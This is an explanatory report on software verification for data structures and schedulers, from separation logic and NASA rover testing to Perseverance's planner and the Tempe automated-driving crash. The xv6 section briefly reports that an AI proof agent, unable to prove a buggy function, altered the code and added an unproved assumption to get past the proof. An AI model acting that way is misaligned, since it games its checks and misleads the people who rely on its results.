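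After merging, a summary of two cells looks the same as a summary of two million, so the analysis can show that a list ends but not that it fits in memory. The analysis also ignores start times, so it would miss the camera program's mistake unless someone added facts about order. Brat and Jonsson thought the basic difficulty with lists was finding good simplifications of this kind. They pointed to an analysis by Arnaud Venet that could track the order of elements, but only in some kinds of list.

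Even now, few tools can verify programs with unbounded lists. Brablec, Dacík and Vojnar (2026) report in *SEAL* that their analyser, which describes memory in separation logic, was one of only four in a software-verification competition that could do so.

### Separation logic

With separation logic, an engineer can prove something about a piece of code by describing only the memory that the code uses. Here is a specification for a command that changes one start time, in minutes past ten:

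{ x ↦ 20 ∗ y ↦ 20 }  [x] := 50  { x ↦ 50 ∗ y ↦ 20 }

- The first pair of braces holds the condition that must be true before the command runs. The second holds the condition that is true afterwards, provided the command finishes.
- x and y are addresses, and x ↦ 20 means that the cell at address x contains 20.
- [x] := 50 is the command. It stores 50 in the cell at address x.
- ∗ means "and separately", so the cells at x and y are different cells.

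If ∗ were an ordinary "and", x and y could be the same address. If they were, the command would also change y's cell to 50, and the last condition would be false.

The proof of the command has to consider only x's cell. The frame rule then extends the result to memory the command does not touch, as *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) explains. An engineer can therefore verify a function once and reuse the proof wherever a program calls it. *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis* (2026) notes that this kind of reasoning lets Infer, an automatic program verifier, handle very large programs.

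To describe lists of any length, engineers use a definition that refers to itself. list(x) is true if x is the end marker and there are no cells, or if

x ↦ (t, n) ∗ list(n)

where t is the start time in the first cell and n is the address of the next. Because ∗ makes each cell separate from all those after it, no cell can appear twice and the list cannot loop back.

Code owns the cells included in its specification and may read or write only those. In the rover example, the executive would own the whole list. The programmers could not prove the camera program's change valid until they arranged for the executive to lend that program the cell. They would also have to prove that the times were still in order before the executive could take the cell back as part of an ordered list.

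### Filling in a structure as the program reads it

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of particular values. At each branch, the tool records the condition for going each way, and a constraint solver looks for inputs that satisfy the conditions. If the input is a list, the tool also has to set the list's form. Brat and Jonsson describe a technique by Willem Visser and Corina Păsăreanu that starts with an unknown list and fills in a field only when the program reads it.

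For example, when a program reads the link in the first cell, the tool tries three possibilities: the list ends there, the link leads back to the same cell, or it leads to a new one. A new cell's link has four possibilities, because it can lead back to either of the two existing cells. If a program follows at most three links, the tool has only ten different forms of the list to consider, however long the real lists are.

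A loop that runs to the end of the list has no such limit, so engineers usually set a maximum length. The technique then covers short lists thoroughly and produces useful tests, but proves nothing about longer lists.

### An experiment with four teams

In the early 2000s, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center compared several tools with ordinary testing on the software of K9, an experimental rover (Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*). K9's executive, like Remote Agent's, carried out plans by running several tasks concurrently.

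The researchers put 12 old bugs from the developers' records back into the code. They used one for training, and another turned out to be unreachable, which left ten. These included deadlocks, errors in carrying out plans and a data race, in which two tasks use the same variable at once and at least one changes it.

Four doctoral students on summer internships and four Ames computer scientists worked in pairs, each pair using a different method. After three days of training, they spent 16 hours on each of three successive versions of the code, each containing seven of the known bugs.

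The testers wrote plans and ran the whole program on them. They used two operating systems and two versions of Java's run-time software to vary the timing of tasks. The run-time analysis pair used JPaX, a tool that examines the record of one run for faults that could have occurred if events had happened in a different order. If one task takes lock 1 and then lock 2, and another takes them in the opposite order, JPaX reports a possible deadlock even if the run finished normally. The model-checking pair used a newer version of Java PathFinder that worked directly on compiled Java programs.

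| Bug | Testing | Run-time analysis | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple deadlock | Found | Found | Found |
| Subtler deadlock | Missed | Found | Found |
| Most complex deadlock | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Data race, in all three versions | Missed | Found in every version | Found in the last version only |

JPaX could not detect the most complex deadlock because the tasks were waiting for signals instead of locks, as Remote Agent's were.

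The run-time analysis pair also did best on errors in carrying out plans, but mostly by reading printed output, as the testers did. The pair had a second tool that could check each run against formulas about timing, but thought the formulas were too much work to write for small plans. The testers missed two bugs that only badly formed plans could trigger. They had intended to try such plans but did not work through the combinations systematically. The model-checking pair had a program for generating every plan up to a certain size, but the researchers had made a mistake in it, so the pair missed one bug until the last version.

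The pair doing the model checking also had to decide how to represent time. The researchers first gave them a simplified model in which any comparison of times could go either way. This kept every real behaviour but added impossible ones, and the pair spent hours establishing that one reported error could not happen as described. They then switched to a more realistic clock, which produced fewer false alarms but could hide real faults. Brat and colleagues considered this a good decision because the pair still found almost all the known bugs.

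The fourth pair ran PolySpace, a commercial static analyser, on a C version of the code. An analysis typically took eight hours. The tool marked so many operations as possibly unsafe that the pair overlooked some obvious errors and reported many false ones. While sorting through the warnings, they found four new logical errors by reading the code carefully. Their results are not comparable with the other pairs' because the code and the kinds of bug were different.

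Only two people used each method, so differences in skill could account for much of the result. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to testing, because the testers had no time to test components separately and several of the researchers had helped to build the other tools. However, the developers had already found all the planted bugs once, so these bugs were probably easier than average to find with conventional methods.

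The pairs also reported 18 bugs that nobody had planted. The researchers left these out of the comparison because they could not tell how many were duplicates. Leaving them out favours model checking, which found only two of the 18, and another pair also found both.

The experiment provides better evidence about the timing of tasks than about data structures such as lists and trees, because it concentrated on about 9,600 of the executive's 35,000 lines and left out much of the code that handles data structures. Brat and colleagues recommend run-time analysis as one of the first techniques to use on new code, because it takes little effort and gives few false alarms. That advice seems sound even on this limited evidence, since JPaX takes so little effort to try. The group later combined the methods, using a model checker to generate plans and a monitor to check how the executive carried them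 out.

### JPL's attempt at a proof

JPL's file system was a harder test of tools for data structures. A program cannot overwrite a page of flash memory without first erasing the whole block that contains it. The file system therefore writes new data elsewhere, keeps track of outdated pages and moves data out of blocks so that it can erase them. It also has to handle worn-out blocks and power failures at any moment.

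Groce and colleagues spent about three months trying to prove the design correct with ACL2, a theorem prover that needs a lot of human guidance. They proved more than 230 theorems, but these only partly verified one function, which creates a directory. One of the main obstacles was showing that the directory tree never contains a loop. A finished proof would have covered only the design, so the team would still have had to connect it to the C code.

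Two automatic tools that build a simplified model from the code failed completely on a 50-line function that tidies file names by removing unnecessary slashes and dots. A third, CBMC, turns all runs up to a certain length into one large logical formula. It verified the function for names of up to six characters, but for longer names it had not finished after a day.

The team had more success with Splat, which combines symbolic execution with real runs. Splat runs the program on one input and records the branch conditions, then changes one of them and uses a solver to find an input that takes the other branch. If an expression is too difficult for the solver, Splat substitutes the value from the real run. It covered all 137 paths for six-character names in two seconds, and 36,857 paths for twelve-character names in just over an hour.

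### Steering real runs

Meanwhile, the team had begun random testing as a stopgap. Their test program performed each operation on both the new file system and a Linux one and compared the results, which let them check for errors without a complete specification. The program also simulated resets and hardware faults, and it mostly reused file names it had already created so that more operations did something useful.

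This testing found dozens of subtle errors. In one, the file system lost its record of damaged blocks after a complicated series of writes and reboots. The team could run a million tests overnight. If each test independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing a certain fault, one night of testing has a 63% chance of finding it, and five nights have a more than 99% chance.

The team then used SPIN, the model checker from the Remote Agent studies, to run the actual C code. SPIN ran an operation, recorded the resulting state and later went back to try a different operation. Even a very small flash memory had trillions of states, so week-long runs did not finish. To save time, the team had SPIN treat states as the same if they matched on certain features. Such states could still lead to different results later, so the search could miss faults. However, it reached every arrangement of page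 types that the team knew to be possible, while random testing reached at most 65% of them, even after three hours.

Splat's results on the low-level storage code depended on what the team treated as the input. The team first had Splat generate the contents of a 504-byte flash memory. In 13 days it produced 79,548 versions, all of which the file system rejected as unreadable. When the team had Splat choose the parameters of read and write operations instead, it quickly found a serious bug. The code added two numbers to check that an operation stayed within bounds, but a sum too large for the computer to store wrapped round to a small number and passed the check. Random testing and SPIN had missed this because the team had restricted both to reasonable values.

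Groce and colleagues concluded that, for complex data structures, using solvers to guide real runs may be more practical than translating the whole program into formulas. Automated testing had found hundreds of errors, while the more ambitious tools could barely handle 50 lines of code. They still wrote that proof with human guidance would be ideal if they had more time and better tools.

The test program also had bugs. Over four months, the testers found several that had hidden very basic errors in the file system. They suspected the test program only because the developers had found those errors by other means.

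### A verified kernel with AI-written proofs

By 2026, proofs took much less effort. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) proved the safety of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system used for teaching. The proof covers the whole kernel, including its memory allocator and file system, as it runs on a detailed model of the hardware. xv6 has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million, or 240 for each line of code. AI agents wrote most of the proof, and the project took 102 days. Nobody has to read the proof, because a program called Rocq checks every step. People still have to judge whether the final theorem states what they want and whether the hardware model is accurate.

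The proof uses separation logic to handle both aliasing and concurrency. Each lock owns the memory it protects, and a processor core that takes the lock owns that memory until it releases the lock. The proof can then treat each function as if it ran alone, although the theorem covers eight cores running at once.

The theorem also covers power failures. For example, if a user saves the word "again" in a file and the computer restarts, a command that reads the file must print "again" or report an error. JPL could only test properties like this. But xv6's file system has a simpler task, because it does not manage worn blocks or move data to erase flash. The proof also assumes that the disk writes each sector completely or not at all.

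xv6's allocator works like a pool, with pages of a single size, and the kernel may still run out of them. The theorem allows the system to fail to start a program in that case. It also does not guarantee that the system ever responds, only that any response is a permitted one.

The agents were good at completing proofs but poor at choosing what to prove. In the file system, they described the contents of individual disk blocks until the researchers made them reason about files and directories instead. One agent could not prove that a function for allocating records for new files was correct, because the function contained a bug. Without noticing the bug, the agent changed the code and added an unproved assumption to get around the problem. An automatic check guards against this by listing every assumption behind the final theorem. The project found 11 bugs in xv6, including some that would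 crash the kernel.

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, tested proof writing separately. They removed the human proofs of 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) from Iris, the separation-logic library that the xv6 proof also uses, and of 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries. An AI agent then proved them all. It proved 79% of the Iris lemmas at the first attempt, and the Iris run took about 380 hours in total.

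The agent may have seen the original proofs in training. Kan and colleagues reply that its nontrivial proofs differ from the originals. The agent also proved 72 lemmas in Lean, another proof language, where nobody had proved them before. But experts wrote every statement it proved, so this success is consistent with the agents' difficulties on xv6.

These results weaken JPL's practical argument against proof, which was largely that it took too long. A team building a flash file system today could reasonably try to prove it correct. The team would still have to specify how the flash behaves when it fails, and check that specification with tests on real hardware.

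### What ownership rules guarantee

Rust and SPARK are programming languages with some of this reasoning built in, so programmers get part of the benefit without writing proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compare owning a cell in separation logic to holding a mutable reference (a pointer that permits changes) in Rust. While one part of a program holds such a reference, no other part can use the same data. Several parts may share the data if none of them changes it. SPARK has similar rules, and copying a pointer that owns a cell transfers ownership to the copy.

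In the rover example, Rust would not let the camera program keep a mutable reference to the second cell while the executive was reading the list. Rust's ownership rules prevent data races as well as premature release of memory. These guarantees depend on the correctness of any code marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for some of the checks. Proofs about Rust's standard libraries matter because those libraries contain such code.

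Rust's rules do not ensure that the data are right. If the executive itself moved the photograph to 10:50 and left the list out of order, the program would still compile. The rules also allow deadlocks and some memory leaks. For example, if two cells keep each other in use through shared ownership, the program never releases either. SPARK's verification tool checks for leaks.

Ownership does not limit total memory either. A Rust version of Spirit's file-system library could have kept every deleted entry without breaking Rust's ownership rules. To bound memory, an engineer has to state a limit, such as 500 cells, and then either prove that the program never exceeds it or check the limit at run time.

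## Planning on the Perseverance rover

Operators can give the planner aboard NASA's Perseverance rover at most 100 activities at a time. JPL also left out the parts of a planning algorithm that make its running time hard to predict. In December 2025, JPL's engineers tried another way to get a plan they could trust. They had a language model propose routes for the rover and checked each one before sending it to Mars.

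### The cost of fixed start times

Before the rover had a planner, operators sent it commands with fixed start times. If one activity ran late, the rover might have to cancel the next, so operators allowed more time than most activities needed. Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022) explain in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* that operators chose durations long enough to limit such cancellations to fewer than one plan in 100. On Curiosity, an older rover that worked the same way, activities finished more than 20% early on average, and the rover then stayed awake until the next start time. Waiting like this wastes energy, which matters for Perseverance because it uses more power when awake than it generates and has to nap to recharge.

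The onboard planner has scheduled the rover's activities since 5 October 2023. Operators now send activities with priorities, permitted start times and conditions, such as taking pictures only after a drive has ended. The planner chooses when each activity starts, when the rover sleeps and when to warm up motors and instruments.

### How the planner builds a schedule

Parjan and Gaines, in *In OBP We Trust*, describe the algorithm as greedy, which means that it settles one activity at a time:

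1. It takes the activity with the highest priority among those it has not yet tried.
2. It starts with the activity's permitted start times and removes any that would conflict with activities already in the schedule, draw too much power or run the battery too low.
3. It adds any heating the activity needs and adjusts the rover's sleep.
4. If everything fits, it puts the activity in the schedule. Otherwise it leaves the activity out.

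The planner does not check whether a choice will block a later activity. It never backtracks, so it does not move or delete an activity it has placed. Remote Agent's planner did backtrack, and some of its searches ran out of time.

To save more time, the planner works on only some of the 100 activities at once. These are its "considered set", and the rest wait in a queue called the hopper. When the rover completes an activity, another from the hopper can take its place in the set.

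### A schedule the planner misses

Suppose the rover is free from 10:00 to 12:00 and can do only one of these activities at a time.

| Priority | Activity | Length | Permitted start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Photograph a rock | 30 minutes | Any time |
| 2 | Measure dust in the air | 30 minutes | 10:00 to 10:15 |
| 3 | Drive | 60 minutes | Any time |

If the planner always picks the earliest time that fits, it schedules the photograph for 10:00. The dust measurement could then start no earlier than 10:30, which is too late, so the planner leaves it out. The drive starts at 10:30, and the rover has nothing to do after 11:30.

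All three activities would have fitted, with the dust measurement at 10:00, the photograph at 10:30 and the drive at 11:00. A backtracking planner could find this schedule by going back and moving the photograph.

Operators can get the same result by giving the dust measurement the highest priority. Of the six possible priority orders, the two that begin with it fit everything in. But the priorities then no longer show which activities matter most. Gaines and colleagues say that priorities are also hard to set, because the planner may rerun in many different situations during the day. They describe a prototype that simulates many possible days to help choose priorities. For the planner's first release, JPL avoided much of the problem by having operators send activities mostly as a single series in a set order.

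In the example, the rover loses a measurement but breaks no safety rule. A greedy planner is therefore acceptable for work that can wait until another day, but it would be a poor way to schedule something the rover cannot do without. JPL did not give the planner control of communication sessions, so the planner has to fit its activities around them.

### Limits on time and memory

JPL's developers could show that this planner always finishes, because every part of its algorithm works through an input of limited size (Reich and Chien, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*). One part of an early version did not fit this argument, a numerical search for the right time to start heating. The developers replaced it with a table that gives the answer in constant time.

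They also derived a formula for the amount of work. For a fixed number of heating periods, its largest term grows with the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the activities multiplies the work by at most eight. The number of possible orders grows much faster, from about 3.6 million for 10 activities to about 2.4 billion billion for 20.

*The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) reports that a scheduling run took six seconds on average in the planner's first year of use. The planner runs on a 133-megahertz processor that it shares with dozens of other tasks. It used 4 megabytes of memory, less than 1% of what was available.

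JPL left out backtracking mainly because the processor is slow, but the effort of verification also influenced the design. A scheduling run takes several seconds, and the planner must not schedule a new activity to start before the run has finished, so it adds nothing new to a fixed period at the start of each schedule. The developers built a model to predict how long each run would take, which would have let them vary this period, but they decided that the gain did not justify the extra code and testing.

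### What still varies

Engineers can reproduce the planner's schedule if it starts from the same conditions. JPL has a tool that runs the flight scheduling code on Earth using conditions the rover recorded and shows each step the planner took.

Conditions on the rover change all day. A separate program, the plan controller, runs about once a second and starts the activities. If one activity ends early, the controller can start the next one sooner. If a motor is colder than expected, the controller can delay an activity while the motor warms up. If the delay is too long, the controller drops the activity from its slot and the planner makes a new schedule. The planner also runs when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected, and every hour while the rover is awake.

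Reich and Chien report between 5 and 55 scheduling runs per sol, averaging about 16. Even if each of 16 runs had only two possible outcomes, a sol could have 65,536 different sequences of outcomes.

An activity can also depend on what happened to another activity, which the software looks for in the current plan and the previous two. If the other activity is in none of them, the software treats the condition as false, even when the condition is that the other activity was not scheduled. This rule is logically odd, but it means that testers have to consider only two earlier plans instead of the rover's whole history.

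### The first test campaign

JPL did most of the testing for the first release in spring 2022, after the rover had spent more than a year on Mars. Parjan and Gaines report that the software satisfied 154 requirements in 32 "verification activities", each a set of related test cases. As in aviation, the team traced each requirement to its tests.

Engineers could check the results of Perseverance's planner more easily than those of Remote Agent's, because the algorithm was simple enough that they could often predict which activities would appear in a schedule. In one test, they supplied 20 activities and allowed the planner to consider only ten. One activity's permitted time had already passed, so it should not have counted toward the ten. The engineers therefore expected the eleventh activity to appear in the first schedule, and it did.

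Other tests examined how one failure affects later activities. In one, the engineers set up a chain of activities, A to D, made A fail and withheld the commands that C needed. The planner left out D as well if D required C to have finished, but D ran normally if its condition also allowed for C never having been scheduled. The rover's drivers planned to use the second type of condition so that losing one activity would not stop everything after it.

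The team had four test systems.

| Test system | Real parts | Simulated parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plansim | The planner's software | Everything else |
| Workstation testbed | All the flight software | The computer, battery, temperatures, mechanisms and instruments |
| Mission testbed | The flight software and computer | The battery, temperatures, mechanisms and instruments |
| Twin rover on Earth | The whole rover | None |

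Most of the formal tests ran on the workstation testbed, at six to eight times real-time speed. JPL ran its performance tests on the mission testbed, which has real flight computers.

Engineers also converted plans that Perseverance had carried out between sols 100 and 600 into a form the planner could use. With these plans to test on, the team dropped its formal Monte Carlo testing, in which a simulator draws conditions at random. Reich and Chien say this testing would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing. Real plans are a good source of typical cases, but they cover only conditions the rover has already encountered. Five hundred sols is about three-quarters of a Martian year, so the plans did not cover every season, which matters because the heating the planner schedules depends on temperature.

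The campaign found and resolved 57 anomalies, and several of the most serious involved heating control. In some cases, operators were given a new rule for avoiding the problem instead of a correction to the code. Reich and Chien later reported higher totals for verification activities (35), test cases (182) and problem reports (59), but a lower total for requirements and related items passed (139), probably because they counted requirements differently.

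### The small role of formal methods

*Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) lists no formal methods for the planner except static analysers. Reich and Chien add tools that monitor memory during tests of individual components and can detect leaks or the use of freed memory. These tools look for programming errors and cannot establish that a schedule will keep a motor warm enough.

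Chien gives several reasons why space projects seldom make more use of formal methods. Proving that a planner makes valid plans requires formal descriptions of its model, its algorithm and what "valid" means. Writing these descriptions takes a lot of work, and any of them may be wrong. Time, battery charge and geometry are hard to represent, and a complete search is often too large. Few engineers have the expertise. Chien still expects formal methods to become essential, because the number of test cases grows very rapidly as autonomous systems become more complex.

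AI-written proofs, like those for the xv6 kernel, have since reduced the labour and expertise that proofs require, but a wrong description is still a serious risk for a planner that relies on tables of heating times.

### Three years in control

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that by 25 September 2025 the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols, with 10,688 scheduling runs. In that period, operators went back to fixed start times only around solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts communication. A later talk with the same title (Chien, 2026) reports more than 400 plans and 700 sols by December 2025.

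If the 384 plans were independent trials, the chance that a plan forces operators back to the old method would be at most about 0.8%, with 95% confidence. This calculation is fairer here than for Remote Agent's tests because these plans came from real use. Still, the result may be partly due to operators learning which plans suit the planner.

Gaines reports five incidents involving flaws in the planner's software during the first year, and two incidents in which the rover lost an activity. The planner also removes some of the spare time that used to separate activities. If taking pictures runs late, it may now delay a drive past its latest start time. Operators can prevent this by setting a time when the rover must stop taking pictures.

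The benefits include nearly 800 metres of extra driving in the first year. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that the rover now spends significantly less time idle. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports a rise of more than 10% in scientific productivity.

### Waypoints from a language model

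The onboard planner decides when Perseverance drives, but not where. People on Earth normally choose the waypoints, and navigation software on the rover finds a way around obstacles between them. For the drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, Claude, Anthropic's language model, generated most of the waypoints. The drives covered 210 and 246 metres, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

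Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL's engineers gave Claude information from their years of driving the rover. Claude analysed images taken from orbit, joined ten-metre segments into a route, then criticised and revised its own work. It wrote the route in Rover Markup Language, the format the rover's drivers use for commands. According to JPL, Claude also used data on the slope of the ground.

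JPL's engineers checked the routes Claude planned because they could not verify Claude itself as JPL had verified the onboard planner. A language model has no short list of rules to inspect, and it may answer the same request differently each time. The engineers made only minor changes to the routes. One was in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides, where they divided the route more finely because ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly.

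They also ran the drive commands through a simulation of the rover, checking more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending the commands to Mars. They used the simulation to predict the rover's positions and look for hazards. A simulation with that many variables is detailed, but it could still cover few situations, for example if it assumed the same amount of grip throughout.

JPL overstated Claude's part when it announced that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". Engineers edited the route, and NASA's map of the second drive shows a short section at the start that human drivers had planned from ground-level images.

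JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows that the rover also chose its own path between waypoints, so nobody could check its exact path in advance. The navigation software could choose routes only inside areas called "keep-in zones". If engineers have good reason to think that all the ground in a zone is safe, they don't need to predict the path through it.

Two successful drives are weak evidence of how often Claude plans a good route. They rule out only failure rates above 78%, at 95% confidence. JPL could accept this uncertainty because it relied on its checks to catch a bad route.

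### Why a plan is easier to check than a planner

To verify a planner, engineers have to show that every plan it could produce is acceptable. They can check a single plan on its own, without knowing how the planner found it, so the check isn't affected if the planner makes random choices or changes from one week to the next.

Checking a plan also usually takes less computation than making one. In the example with the dust measurement, a checker would compare three start times with their permitted ranges and check that none of the three pairs of activities overlapped. With 20 activities, it would check 20 start times and 190 pairs, while a planner might have to search through billions of billions of possible orders.

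Boddy, Harp and Nelson (2004) describe an example from the Boeing 777 in *CLOCKWORK*, a report for NASA. Honeywell's information system for the aircraft needed a timetable for sharing processors and data connections. An AI search program found the timetable on the ground, and an independent tool, written with more conventional methods, then verified it. Honeywell installed the timetable on the aircraft as a set of fixed tables, and the FAA certified the system.

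The aircraft carries only the finished timetable, so the search program that produces it can use any amount of memory and take a different path on each run. Boddy and colleagues recognised that a fixed timetable would be too simple for an autonomous spacecraft, and the time Perseverance wasted under its old method supports their view.

JPL's engineers had time to examine Claude's waypoints because Claude produced them on Earth, before the drive. They can't examine each change to a schedule that changes about 16 times a day on Mars, because signals take a long time to arrive and contact is limited. Either they have to establish beforehand that an onboard planner can be trusted, or its decisions have to be checked on the rover.

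JPL restricted the planning algorithm and also relied on separate checks. Perseverance's planner starts activities through the same command software that operators use, so the checks that guard against human mistakes apply to it too. Other monitors track the battery, power use and temperatures. This division seems sensible, because the restrictions limit the algorithm's running time and memory use, while the separate checks can catch some of its bad decisions.

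### When the checker's model is wrong

A checker compares a plan with a model of the world, and the model may be wrong. The risk is greatest when the planner uses the same model, as in some of Remote Agent's tests. Some run-time checks on the EO-1 satellite had the same weakness, because developers generated them automatically from the planner's descriptions of activities and resources, as Chien explains in the 2022 paper.

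A separate model can also be wrong. In autumn 2024, Perseverance's team expected little trouble on Summerland Trail, a slope that started at 15 to 20 degrees and looked like ground that Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed before. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Roving on the Edge* that the wheels got very little grip and many drives ended in faults, even after the team allowed more slipping. The rover eventually climbed the slope by driving across it and backwards to reach rockier ground.

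Human drivers planned that route, but it would probably have passed a simulation that assumed normal grip, whoever planned it. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover's navigation software also does not fully account for slipping, because it assesses terrain by its shape. The faults on Summerland Trail were triggered by checks during the drive that used measurements of how far the rover was slipping.

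Engineers can also check a result by producing it twice. Perseverance has a program that works out the rover's position by comparing its pictures with a map made from orbit. The program runs on a fast commercial processor whose memory has begun to fail. The same input started to give slightly different positions, less than a millimetre apart. The team found at least 46 unreliable bits and stopped the program from using the areas of memory that contained them. The rover also accepts a position only if two runs agree to within about 10 centimetres.

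On 2 February 2026 the first run failed, the next two gave identical positions, and the rover accepted the result. Repeating the run is a good check against random memory faults, but it can't catch an error in the map, which would lead every run to the same wrong position.

If a checker sometimes makes mistakes, the quality of the planner still matters, because a worse planner gives the checker more bad plans to miss. Suppose a checker accepts every good plan and rejects 99% of bad ones. If 90% of a planner's proposals are good, only about 0.1% of the plans that pass are bad, but if 10% of the proposals are good, that share rises to about 8%.

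### After a rejection

When a checker rejects a plan, the planner has to propose another. If half of its proposals are acceptable and each attempt is independent, ten attempts will all fail only about once in a thousand times. But attempts may fail for the same reason, and more attempts won't help if the goals are impossible. Each new proposal also adds a chance that an imperfect checker will accept a bad plan.

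For the December drives, JPL could have had people write the waypoints again. The worst likely result was a lost day of driving. Similarly, engineers working on the Boeing timetable could have rerun the search before installing anything on an aircraft.

Two first-year incidents with the onboard planner each caused the rover to lose an activity. In one, operators activated a plan in an unusual way, through an orbiter, which exposed a software flaw that made the rover reject the plan file. A parked rover can usually wait for new instructions, but a spacecraft that must fire its engine within minutes to enter orbit needs a simpler plan on board that engineers have already checked.

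## Automated driving: the Tempe crash and simulations that do not repeat

Unlike a parked rover, which can wait for new instructions, a car in traffic has to predict within a second or two where everyone around it is going. To do this, its software keeps in memory a changing list of the objects its sensors have detected. The way one car's software handled this list contributed to a death in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

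### A list of moving objects

Driving software typically updates its list many times a second:

1. It matches each new detection to an object already on the list, mostly by position.
2. It adds an entry for any detection that matches nothing, and deletes objects that the sensors have stopped detecting.
3. It updates each object's position, speed and class, such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian".
4. It predicts where each object will go.

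Engineers call each entry a track. The track's history matters because a single reading from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, shows where an object is but not how it is moving. Two readings give only a rough speed. If each position may be wrong by up to 10 centimetres, the speed calculated from readings a tenth of a second apart may be wrong by up to 2 metres per second, which is faster than most people walk. With readings a full second apart, the error is at most 0.2 metres per second.

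The car in Tempe was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the system predicted the paths of objects. The system classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then gave most objects a goal based on their class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally have the goal of continuing along that lane. The system predicted an object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions.

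If an object's class changed, however, the system stopped using its earlier positions. It treated objects in the "other" class as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict their path from their speed as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

### How a walking person becomes stationary

Here is an example with invented numbers. A woman is crossing a road at 1.4 metres per second, and the car's lane begins 6 metres from where the sensors first detect her. The software updates her track every half second and changes its classification of her each time.

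| Time | Distance walked | Class | Prediction with her full history | Prediction without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.7 m | Other | Enters the lane in 3.8 s | Stays at 0.7 m |
| 1.0 s | 1.4 m | Vehicle | Enters the lane in 3.3 s | Stays at 1.4 m |
| 1.5 s | 2.1 m | Bicycle | Enters the lane in 2.8 s | Stays at 2.1 m |

Every position in the table is correct, but her movement appears only in the differences between rows, and the software discards the earlier row each time. It therefore predicts that she will stay where she is, even though its last three predictions put her in three different places.

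As with the robot's route planner, storing the data in a fixed array would not prevent the mistake.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The woman in Tempe was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the system recorded.

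| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
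| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected her in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Even when her classification briefly stayed the same, the system predicted her path wrongly because it had only a brief history of her movement and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. A longer history would have shown her moving sideways.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so and detected an emergency. Its designers had worried that false alarms would cause needless hard braking, so they made the system delay braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. When the second ended, the system could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. It was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually in that situation instead of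 braking hard. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

If the system had predicted correctly 2.5 seconds before impact, the car could still have stopped. It was then about 48 metres away. The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and took 1.4 seconds to build up to that rate, so stopping from 44.6 miles per hour would have taken about 42 metres.

### The operator, the company and the state

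The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the software, as the probable cause. She was distracted by her phone, which records show was streaming a video throughout the trip. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The board calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

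The board also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The company had not properly assessed the risks, seldom checked on its operators, and had no adequate defence against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. In autumn 2017 it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing.

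Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic, but closed-course tests with a crash dummy also favoured Volvo's system.

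These findings show that the lost history was one of several causes. They also show how much Uber relied on the operator to make up for the software's limitations.

### Testing sequences of classes

The software appears to have worked as its designers intended, so verification against the design would not have found a fault. The design was wrong for roads where people cross between crosswalks, and checking for that kind of error is part of validation.

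Tests on single frames would probably have missed the problem too. A detection test would have passed, because the sensors picked up the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. A classification test would have recorded some wrong labels, which engineers expect, but it would not have shown that a series of wrong labels can hide a person's movement.

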